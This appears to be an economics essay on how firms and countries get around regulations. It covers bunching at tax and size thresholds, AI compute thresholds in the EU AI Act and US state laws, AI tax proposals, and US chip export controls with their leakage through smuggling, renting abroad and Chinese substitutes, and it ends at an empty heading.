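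Subsidies and help with competition also leak when the total is more or less fixed in the short run, as with job vacancies in a depressed town. A programme that makes some people better competitors can then only change who gets the jobs. Apprenticeship subsidies did better because they increased the number of places. A grant that helps one AI company recruit from a small pool of specialists is more like the French programme, unless it also pays to train more specialists.

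Measured leakage can be low because the government weakened the policy to prevent it. Free permits kept European factories in place partly by sparing them most of the cost of the carbon price, and British banks would have lost less business to foreign branches if the regulator had required less of them. A policy's net effect depends on the size of its direct effect as well as the offset rate, so a strict rule with an offset of 50% can achieve more than a mild one that nobody avoids.

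## Whether firms change what they do or only what is measured

Samsung and LG had to move factories to avoid American duties. Firms can often avoid a policy much more cheaply by changing the number it depends on. A law aimed at "research" or "dangerous AI" has to rely on something an official can check, such as the research spending in a firm's accounts or the FLOP a developer used to train a model. If a firm can change that figure without changing the activity behind it, the law will appear to have worked when it hasn't.

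### Bunching at a threshold

Many rules start at a threshold, so firms that would otherwise fall just on the wrong side have a strong reason to cross it. Economists call the resulting cluster of firms "bunching" and use it to estimate how many firms responded.

Suppose a government cuts taxes for firms that spend at least 3% of their sales on research. Without the tax cut, the number of firms at each level of research spending would fall smoothly as the level rises. Economists estimate that curve from firms far from the threshold, which have no reason to respond, and compare it with the actual numbers.

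| Research as a share of sales | Firms expected without the tax cut | Firms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2% | 140 | 140 |
| 2–2.5% | 120 | 90 |
| 2.5–3% | 100 | 60 |
| 3–3.5% | 85 | 155 |
| 3.5–4% | 70 | 70 |

There are 70 fewer firms than expected below the 3% threshold and 70 more than expected just above it. If the missing firms each moved from the middle of their band to exactly 3%, 30 of them raised their reported figure by 0.75 percentage points and 40 by 0.25. That would raise average reported research across the 305 firms in the three affected bands from 2.69% to 2.80% of sales, an increase of 4%.

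The pile-up shows that firms responded, but not how. They may have hired scientists, or they may have moved some managers' salaries into the research column. To tell the difference, economists also need figures for the firms' other costs. If the firms only renamed existing costs, those figures should fall by as much as reported research spending rose.

### Chinese firms and research spending

China's InnoCom programme works much like this example. After a 2008 reform, the normal corporate income tax rate was 25%, but approved high-tech firms paid 15%. To qualify, a large firm had to spend 3% of its sales on research, a medium-sized firm 4% and a small firm 6%. It also had to sell high-tech products, employ enough graduates and pass an audit. For a firm with sales of 300 million yuan and taxable profits of 30 million, raising research spending from 2.9% to 3% of sales cost 0.3 million yuan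 and saved 3 million in tax.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Of the three thresholds, firms bunched only at the one for their own size. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before the reform and started bunching only after they lost them. In 2011 the programme raised reported research by 10% among small firms near their threshold, 17% among medium-sized firms and 25% among large ones.

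Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The drop alone doesn't prove relabelling, because firms that choose to qualify may differ from firms that don't, and some may have started to record research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model of firms' choices to the data and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. Because reported research includes work the firms would have done anyway, relabelling must account for a larger share of the increase.

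Firms could also have reached the threshold by reporting lower sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. The tax office has invoices from a firm's customers, and managers don't like to report low sales because their superiors judge them on sales. Nobody outside the firm keeps a similar record of whether an office salary counts as research.

A tax credit for every yuan of research is normally better than a threshold, since it also rewards firms far from 3%. But when relabelling is easy, Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can get more real research for the same money, because fewer firms apply and officials can audit each one more closely. Making the tax cut bigger or the threshold lower attracts firms with more to gain from relabelling.

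### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly reports on its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to have exactly the same number the next year (12%) than firms with 47 (4%) or 52 (2%).

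In most countries the number of firms falls with size in a regular pattern. In France the pattern breaks at 50 employees and resumes at about 59, but at a lower level, so there are fewer large firms than you would expect from the number of small ones. Garicano and colleagues used this gap to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages don't fall enough to absorb the cost. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%.

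These estimates assume that most firms with 49 employees on paper really have 49. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) report that a significant proportion deliberately under-report. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, note that the peak at 49 and the lasting drop after it both appear in data that employers report themselves. A firm might employ 53 people and declare 49. If many do this, the rules keep fewer firms small and cost the economy less than the records suggest, but they also protect fewer workers.

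Garicano and colleagues checked for evasion and report that their results hold. They also find a drop at 50 in payroll data, though a less clear one. The two groups agree that firms respond to the threshold. But if much of the response is only a change in what firms report, the 3.4% figure is too high.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars weaken in steps as weight increases. A carmaker whose model misses its target can make the engine more efficient or add enough weight to reach the next step. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that vehicle weights bunched at the steps and estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles had become heavier, by 110 kg on average. The added weight was real, so the cars used more fuel and were more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $1 billion a year.

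The government had a reason to take weight into account, because a single target would be much harder to meet for large cars than for small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target that every car had to meet. A single target with tradable credits was more efficient still. Makers of large cars could buy credits from makers of small ones, and nobody gained by adding weight.

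### Compute thresholds in law

Laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models need the most supervision. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can test a model's capabilities only afterwards.

| Law | Threshold | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can add or exempt models | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
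| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users. Stopping training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore a less reliable way to avoid regulation than stopping hiring at 49 employees.

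California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Its revenue test includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't get under $500 million by splitting itself up. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to SB 53. The Trump administration opposes such state laws, and that same month it directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge them in court.

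Modified models are harder to deal with, because many companies build on models that others have trained. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three other companies improve it in turn, each adding 30% to the total compute so far. The final model has used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the original amount, but none of the three companies has exceeded the one-third threshold. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, so it could still decide that one of them has a provider's duties.

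### What training compute misses

A threshold also loses force when developers find other ways to make models capable, even if they aren't trying to avoid the law.

Distillation is one of them. Suppose a developer has a model with 1 trillion parameters that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and wants a small model that shares some of its abilities. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU also counts compute that developers use to generate training data. If the large model writes 1 trillion of the tokens, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold, although the small model draws on a training run that used forty times as much compute. An early version of New York's bill tried to deal with this by explicitly covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute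 cost more than $5 million.

Another problem is that the laws count every FLOP equally, whichever stage of training it is used in. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general text, then train it further on particular tasks, for example by rewarding it when its code passes a test. A FLOP used on well-chosen tasks can add much more ability than one used on more general text, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

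None of the three thresholds counts inference, so developers can still use more of it to make up for less training.

Lawmakers could respond by lowering the thresholds, but that would cover more models that are harmless. California's law instead has a state agency recommend updates each year from 2027, and the Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Regulators could also rely more on a developer's size, because a company with $500 million in revenue can't avoid a revenue test by distilling its models.

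### Evidence on whether developers stay below the line

There is no good public evidence on whether any AI developer has kept a training run below a legal threshold to avoid the rules. The closest case is in hardware, where Nvidia slowed down the chips it sold to China just enough to comply with the first American chip export controls.

A bunching study of AI models would be hard. Chen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of tax returns, but few models have come near 10²⁵ FLOP, and many developers don't publish their training compute. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If ten developers all stopped at 9 × 10²⁴, estimates for their models might range from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the pile-up would disappear. A real cluster below the threshold could also have another cause. Chinese developers may train smaller models because they can't get enough chips, for example.

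Leading companies probably have little incentive to stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second in training, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Frontier labs spend far more than that on a model, and they would give up their main product if they stopped there. Smaller developers have more reason to stay just below the threshold because safety testing is a larger share of their costs, so any bunching is more likely among them.

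### Choosing what to tax

The tax proposals that American politicians and executives made in 2026 differ mainly in what they would measure. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several: the investor Mark Cuban suggested a charge per token, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on data centres' energy use, and Amodei floated a 3% levy on revenue from AI models.

| What the government taxes | How a company can pay less without serving its customers differently |
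|---|---|
| Chips | Rent chips abroad, or keep old ones for longer |
| Computing where it takes place | Run the same models in another state or country |
| Tokens | Split text into fewer tokens, or run an open model on its own machines |
| Final consumption of AI services | Record sales abroad, bundle AI into another product, or claim business use |

Chips are easy to count and few companies make them, but a tax on chips, or on computing generally, falls on AI as a means of production. Suppose a firm can do a job for 100 with AI, including 60 for computing, or for 105 without it. A 10% tax on computing raises the cost with AI to 106, so the firm switches to the more wasteful method. If the government taxes the finished product instead, the firm pays the same tax either way and keeps the cheaper method. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, therefore separate taxes on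 final AI services from taxes on productive capital. They add that it may eventually become desirable to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate for themselves.

This reasoning applies to a government that mainly wants revenue. If it wants firms to keep more workers, the switch from 106 to 105 is the result it wants. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that arguments for such taxes rest on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. A compute tax also makes safety researchers' experiments more expensive.

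Computing is simple to tax where it takes place, because electricity companies already meter the power it uses. Under a proposed tax on data centres of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site that uses 100 megawatts all year would pay about $46 million. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that this tax would penalise data centres that use clean power and encourage companies to move. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that it is much harder to separate AI from a data centre's other work than to measure its electricity. Virginia has nevertheless approved what they describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Microsoft's decision to move its Azure service out of Washington State shows how a company may respond to a tax of this kind.

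### A simulated levy on AI value

Wossnig simulates what a country can tax if foreigners own the AI it uses, as in Britain. In the simulation, the foreign owner charges local firms a licence fee for its models, equal to about 13% of the country's output. Corporate income tax misses this fee because local firms deduct it from their profits as a cost.

Wossnig tests a 10% levy on the value that AI produces in the country and a 30% tax on licence fees leaving it. The levy raises about 3.7% of output and the tax on fees about 3.9%, whether all the AI servers are in the country or 80% of them move abroad. A tax on the servers themselves would lose revenue as they left, although the paper doesn't give a simulated figure for the loss.

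This result follows largely from how Wossnig defines the taxes. If a tax doesn't depend on where servers are, moving them doesn't change its revenue. In practice, tax officials still have to establish how much AI value belongs to their country, and companies can influence the answer. In a further experiment, the owner can record part of its licence income in a low-tax country. With both taxes in place, making this easier cuts the taxing country's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, an offset of about 30%, even though no servers or customers move.

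The levy has other drawbacks. In Wossnig's model, when the owner can respond to taxes by supplying less AI, output eventually falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue is 5–25% lower than without that response, but still rises with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate tested. The size of these effects depends on assumptions, including a mature AI industry with large, lasting profits. The levy also poses a diplomatic problem, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies' revenue. Canada has repealed its tax on that revenue.

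A tax on the largest AI companies is easier to avoid in the United States, where they are based. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, argues that such a tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. Wossnig accepts this for a tax on American providers, but not for a levy on all AI used in a country, which would also apply to foreign models.

### The case for and against token taxes

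Most AI companies already charge developers by the token, so a token tax could use their existing bills. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, make the fullest case for one. They worry that AI will shrink revenue from taxes on wages, which rich countries tax much more heavily than capital. Their tax would be a percentage of the bill for tokens. The customer's country would collect it wherever the servers were, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt use by other businesses.

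Cuban's proposal, a fixed charge per token, is much easier to avoid. Each provider decides how its software splits text into tokens. If it changes the method so that a 1,300-token reply takes only 1,000, the tax falls by 23% and the customer gets the same reply. Dave Friedman made this objection in a response to Cuban. He also pointed out that the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to 5 cents, a charge of $1 per million would go from a 10% tax to a 2,000% tax.

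A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids both problems, because the number of tokens no longer matters. But it also weakens one of Irwin and his co-authors' arguments for taxing tokens rather than FLOP. They argue that a developer that halves the computing needed for a reply would pay half as much FLOP tax but the same token tax. This is true of a fixed charge per token, whereas a percentage tax falls along with the price if competition makes developers pass the saving on to customers.

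Enforcement depends on records that someone else can check, as it did with Chinese firms' sales. AI models often produce hidden reasoning tokens that only the provider can count. A provider can also secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it names. Irwin and his co-authors want cloud companies, which run many of the models, to keep independent logs. If the logs were unreliable, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the model. They concede that the first two methods are still unsolved problems, so a token tax today would require inspections, which companies resist because they expose trade secrets.

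A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own chips would have no bill to tax, and the authorities might never know. Irwin and his co-authors suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would turn a tax on tokens partly into a system for monitoring hardware. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a certain threshold, which would give small companies a reason to stay small, as the French rules do.

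A percentage tax on AI services still needs a legal definition of AI. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its word processor without raising the price, officials have to decide how much of the subscription to tax. A general consumption tax avoids this problem by taxing all the company's sales at the same rate, so the company gains nothing by renaming a product. But it doesn't make AI more expensive relative to everything else, so it can't do much to change how firms use AI.

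## Whether restricting an input holds back its users or speeds up substitutes

Nvidia slowed down its chips for China in response to one version of a rule that the United States has since rewritten several times. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep Chinese companies from getting the chips that advanced AI needs. These controls are the largest real test of compute as a point of leverage. Defenders say the shortage is holding Chinese developers back, while critics say it is leading China to learn to make its own chips. A shortage could do first one and then the other, so we need to know how quickly each effect happens as well as how large it is.

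### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips |
| November 2023 | Tighter limits take effect and cover the versions Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
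| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20, its next chip for China, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume, but China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case, where it had presumed it would refuse |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which kept the fast arithmetic but had slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in about a year. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth.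 It is poor for training, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, provided that whoever sends the chips files reports. The rule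 took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

### Smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI bases this unit on an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's figure is 452,000.

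Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and the press as having left legal supply chains, then scaled up the total by assuming that reporters and investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody knows. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

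Smuggling also depends on which chips can be sold legally. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China during the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, and demand on the grey market seems to have fallen when the ban ended. Smuggled chips are therefore a substitute for legal ones for at least some buyers, who turn to smugglers when legal sales are banned.

Smuggling raises the price of chips for buyers, much as a tax would. One broker sold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%, and another sold $50 million worth for $103 million. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. If Chinese companies had no other way to get computing, they would probably bid prices up much further, so these mark-ups suggest that many of them had an alternative at a similar cost. Buyers also take on the risk of breakdowns, since Nvidia won't repair a large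 cluster of smuggled chips.

### Renting chips abroad

That alternative was probably a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres (with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they had from any other source. Renting was a legal way round the controls, and it gave access to newer chips than Nvidia could sell in China, at close to the normal market price.

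Chinese companies seem able to do large-scale training on these chips, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of delays in sending data over long distances. Such delays could make the chips less useful than their number suggests, but a developer can copy its training data to the foreign site once and leave it there. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so it probably uses those chips for more than answering customers' questions.

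BIS was slow to act partly because its powers cover the movement of goods. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that it was unclear whether the agency could regulate cloud computing. The November rule attaches the condition to the chips, so a data centre that wants more chips has to monitor its customers.

Two details of the rule make it easier for companies to adapt. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough for experiments and serving customers, but awkward for one very large training run. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs recommendation systems and also develops large language models, and an inspector outside the building can't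 easily tell which of the two a chip is running.

### Chinese-made chips

By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips, and Huawei made more than three quarters of that. Many of these chips contained foreign parts. Epoch AI cited a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, that found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts.

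Memory now limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. That output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls on chipmaking machines also keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from packing transistors as densely as TSMC does.

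The cost of switching from American to Chinese chips depends on the job. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of Huawei's new Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia, but the same memory bandwidth from either company. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, while generating a reply token by token during inference depends heavily on bandwidth. Chinese chips should therefore replace American ones in inference first.

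Chinese developers seem to be adopting domestic substitutes for Western chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Reliable evidence about training is harder to find. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of the claims Cunningham set out to check in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

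### More efficient training

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the standard example of innovation under the controls. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with deliberately slow connections. Its engineers rewrote the software so that each chip kept calculating while data was in transit, and reserved about a seventh of each chip's processing units for managing data transfers. V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar ability released earlier that year, took more than ten times as much.

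The controls clearly prompted the work on slow connections, but they did not cause all of the saving. Well before 2022, Google and others had developed models that use only some of their parameters, and every developer wants to get more from its chips. The controls also left DeepSeek with a large stock of chips that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built up for trading. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that only four other Chinese companies had as many at the time.

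How far efficiency offsets the controls depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with half the chips can reach the same level about eight months later. If the aim is to keep China below some dangerous level, efficiency will eventually offset the controls completely. But if the aim is to preserve an American lead, improvements that everybody shares don't reduce it, because American developers can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to many more chips.

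### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, replaces computing that a developer would otherwise need to work out how to make a model good at something.

Collecting another model's outputs is cheap. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the collection would have cost about $800,000, roughly the price of 20 B300 chips.

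In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside these companies can convert distillation's contribution into H100-equivalents, so the tables of chips leave it out.

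Unlike the other routes, distillation depends on the leader's own progress. A follower can copy what the best American model does today, but not abilities that no American company sells yet. In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Better security could reduce the second part. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

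### How much of the lost computing came back

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | Cost compared with buying Nvidia chips normally |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Normal prices, but mostly weaker chips |
| Smuggling | 452,000 (Epoch AI: 660,000) | Typically 1.5 to 2 times the price, without repairs |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | Little extra until November 2026 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | About 3.4 times as much per unit of arithmetic |
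| Total | 2.8 million | |

Most of these figures are ChinaTalk's central estimates, and its 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nobody knows what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which we also need to calculate an offset rate. Nvidia has said that China historically accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide, they would have bought 4 million. They legally imported 460,000, so on this assumption the controls directly reduced their legal imports by about 3.5 million.

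Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips supplied 2.4 million. If none of that would have existed without the controls, the offset rate is 67%. But Huawei was making AI chips before 2022, and ByteDance would have wanted data centres abroad anyway. If half of the rented and domestic computing would have existed regardless, the rate is 40%. The total is so uncertain that the 67% estimate could rise above 100%. Still, the central estimates suggest that the controls left Chinese companies with substantially less computing than they would otherwise have had, and that the largest offset came from a source the rules allowed.

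Worldwide, the offset has probably been close to complete. The controls removed buyers from a market with rigid supply. Nvidia has sold nearly every advanced chip it could get made since 2023, so the chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy went to other customers. The controls have changed who develops AI much more than how much AI development happens. That suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it does little to slow AI development worldwide.

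### Signs of restraint and signs of adaptation

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what China can do with its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. That is $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a server full of H100s draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has enough electricity to supply the extra power, but the shortage of chips is harder to overcome. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

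National figures, which are a better basis for judging a country than one site, show the same pattern. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Bresnick writes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export. Ahmed reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as Washington tightens chip controls and steps up its campaign against distillation.

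The quality of Chinese models is evidence for the other side. *US vs China*, an online compilation, cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from 17.5–31.6 points in early 2023. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

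Kimi K3, often cited as proof that the controls have failed, may mainly be evidence that they leaked. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and of using others remotely through Thailand. If that is right, the model is weak evidence about whether China can replace American chips. A government can close a leak, as BIS tried to do in November, but it can't undo what China learns by developing a good substitute.

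Benchmarks also don't show some effects of a chip shortage. A company with few chips can use most of them to train one impressive model, then struggle to serve it or run fewer experiments for the next one. Chinese developers have partly avoided the problem of serving their models by publishing them for anyone to run. Bresnick counts at least 16 companies outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, many of them on American chips. The November rule restricts computing for Chinese companies, so it seems not to affect this arrangement.

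### What earlier shortages did to innovation

During the American Civil War, the North blockaded Southern ports and cut off the source of about three quarters of Britain's cotton. W. Walker Hanlon (2015) studied how British inventors responded. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was shorter, dirtier and harder to spin, and patents for machines to clean and prepare it jumped. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton because much more of it was on the market. As the new machines spread and mills learned to make better use of it, its relative price rose back to the pre-war level, even though the supply was still larger than before.

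All this took only a few years, which gives some support to the expectation that China will adapt. But in the meantime, British cotton consumption fell by more than half between 1860 and 1862, and hundreds of thousands of people in Lancashire lost their work. After the war, American cotton regained its dominant place, so the new machines did not make Britain permanently independent of it.

Laura Alfaro and three co-authors (2025) studied a more recent restriction, China's sharp cut to its export quotas for rare earths in 2010. China then produced nearly all the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, lasers and electronics. After the cut, industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths patented more ways of using them, mainly to get more out of the scarce input, and increased their exports over the following years. The theory of directed technical change predicts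 this difference from the cotton case. Indian cotton was a close substitute for American cotton, so improving it was profitable. Factories have few replacements for rare earths, so they gained more from using less of them.

The chip controls have prompted inventions that replace the restricted input and inventions that use less of it. Ascend chips are a substitute for Nvidia's, as Indian cotton was for American cotton, while DeepSeek's software does more with scarce chips. The rare-earth case suggests that input-saving inventions come sooner than substitutes and threaten the supplier's position less. Fifteen years after the quotas, China still refined most of the world's rare earths, and it could disrupt foreign factories when it restricted exports again in 2025.

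Neither case had an equivalent of the controls on chipmaking machines. The North didn't stop Lancashire from importing Indian cotton or building machines to clean it. The United States restricts chips and also the tools and memory that China needs to make replacements, which keeps the supply of substitutes inelastic for longer. But these wider controls also give China a reason to reinvent a whole supply chain, including parts it would otherwise have imported.

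Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei (2024) used patents to measure how far Chinese and American technology had separated in each field. Chinese companies in fields that had separated more filed more patents, but they were less productive and investors valued them less. These are correlations over a period that began long before the chip controls. They fit the idea that companies cut off from the best technology work hard to reinvent it, and that having to do so leaves them worse off.

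Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that export controls on Chinese customers had also hurt their American suppliers, reducing the suppliers' total market value by $130 billion. The suppliers' profits, bank lending and employment fell too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* uses the study to argue that the controls will badly damage American makers of chipmaking equipment, leaving them less money for research. But the New York Fed economists also found that suppliers dropped Chinese customers the government had not restricted, so in this respect the suppliers' response amplified the controls.

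### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. This is an argument about market size. A ban gives Huawei the entire Chinese market, and with it the revenue for research and thousands of programmers who find and fix faults in its software. Those improvements remain if the ban ends. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they write their programs for Nvidia's software, and few will put up with Huawei's.

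Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, adds that comparisons of single chips understate what China can do. Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them with fast connections, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This requires enough chips, which Huawei does not currently have.

China's own policy weakens Huang's argument. When the United States let H20 sales resume in 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports. If China intends to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, selling it more chips won't keep it dependent for long, and the controls have done less to cause its push for self-reliance than Huang supposed.

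### The defenders' case for withholding

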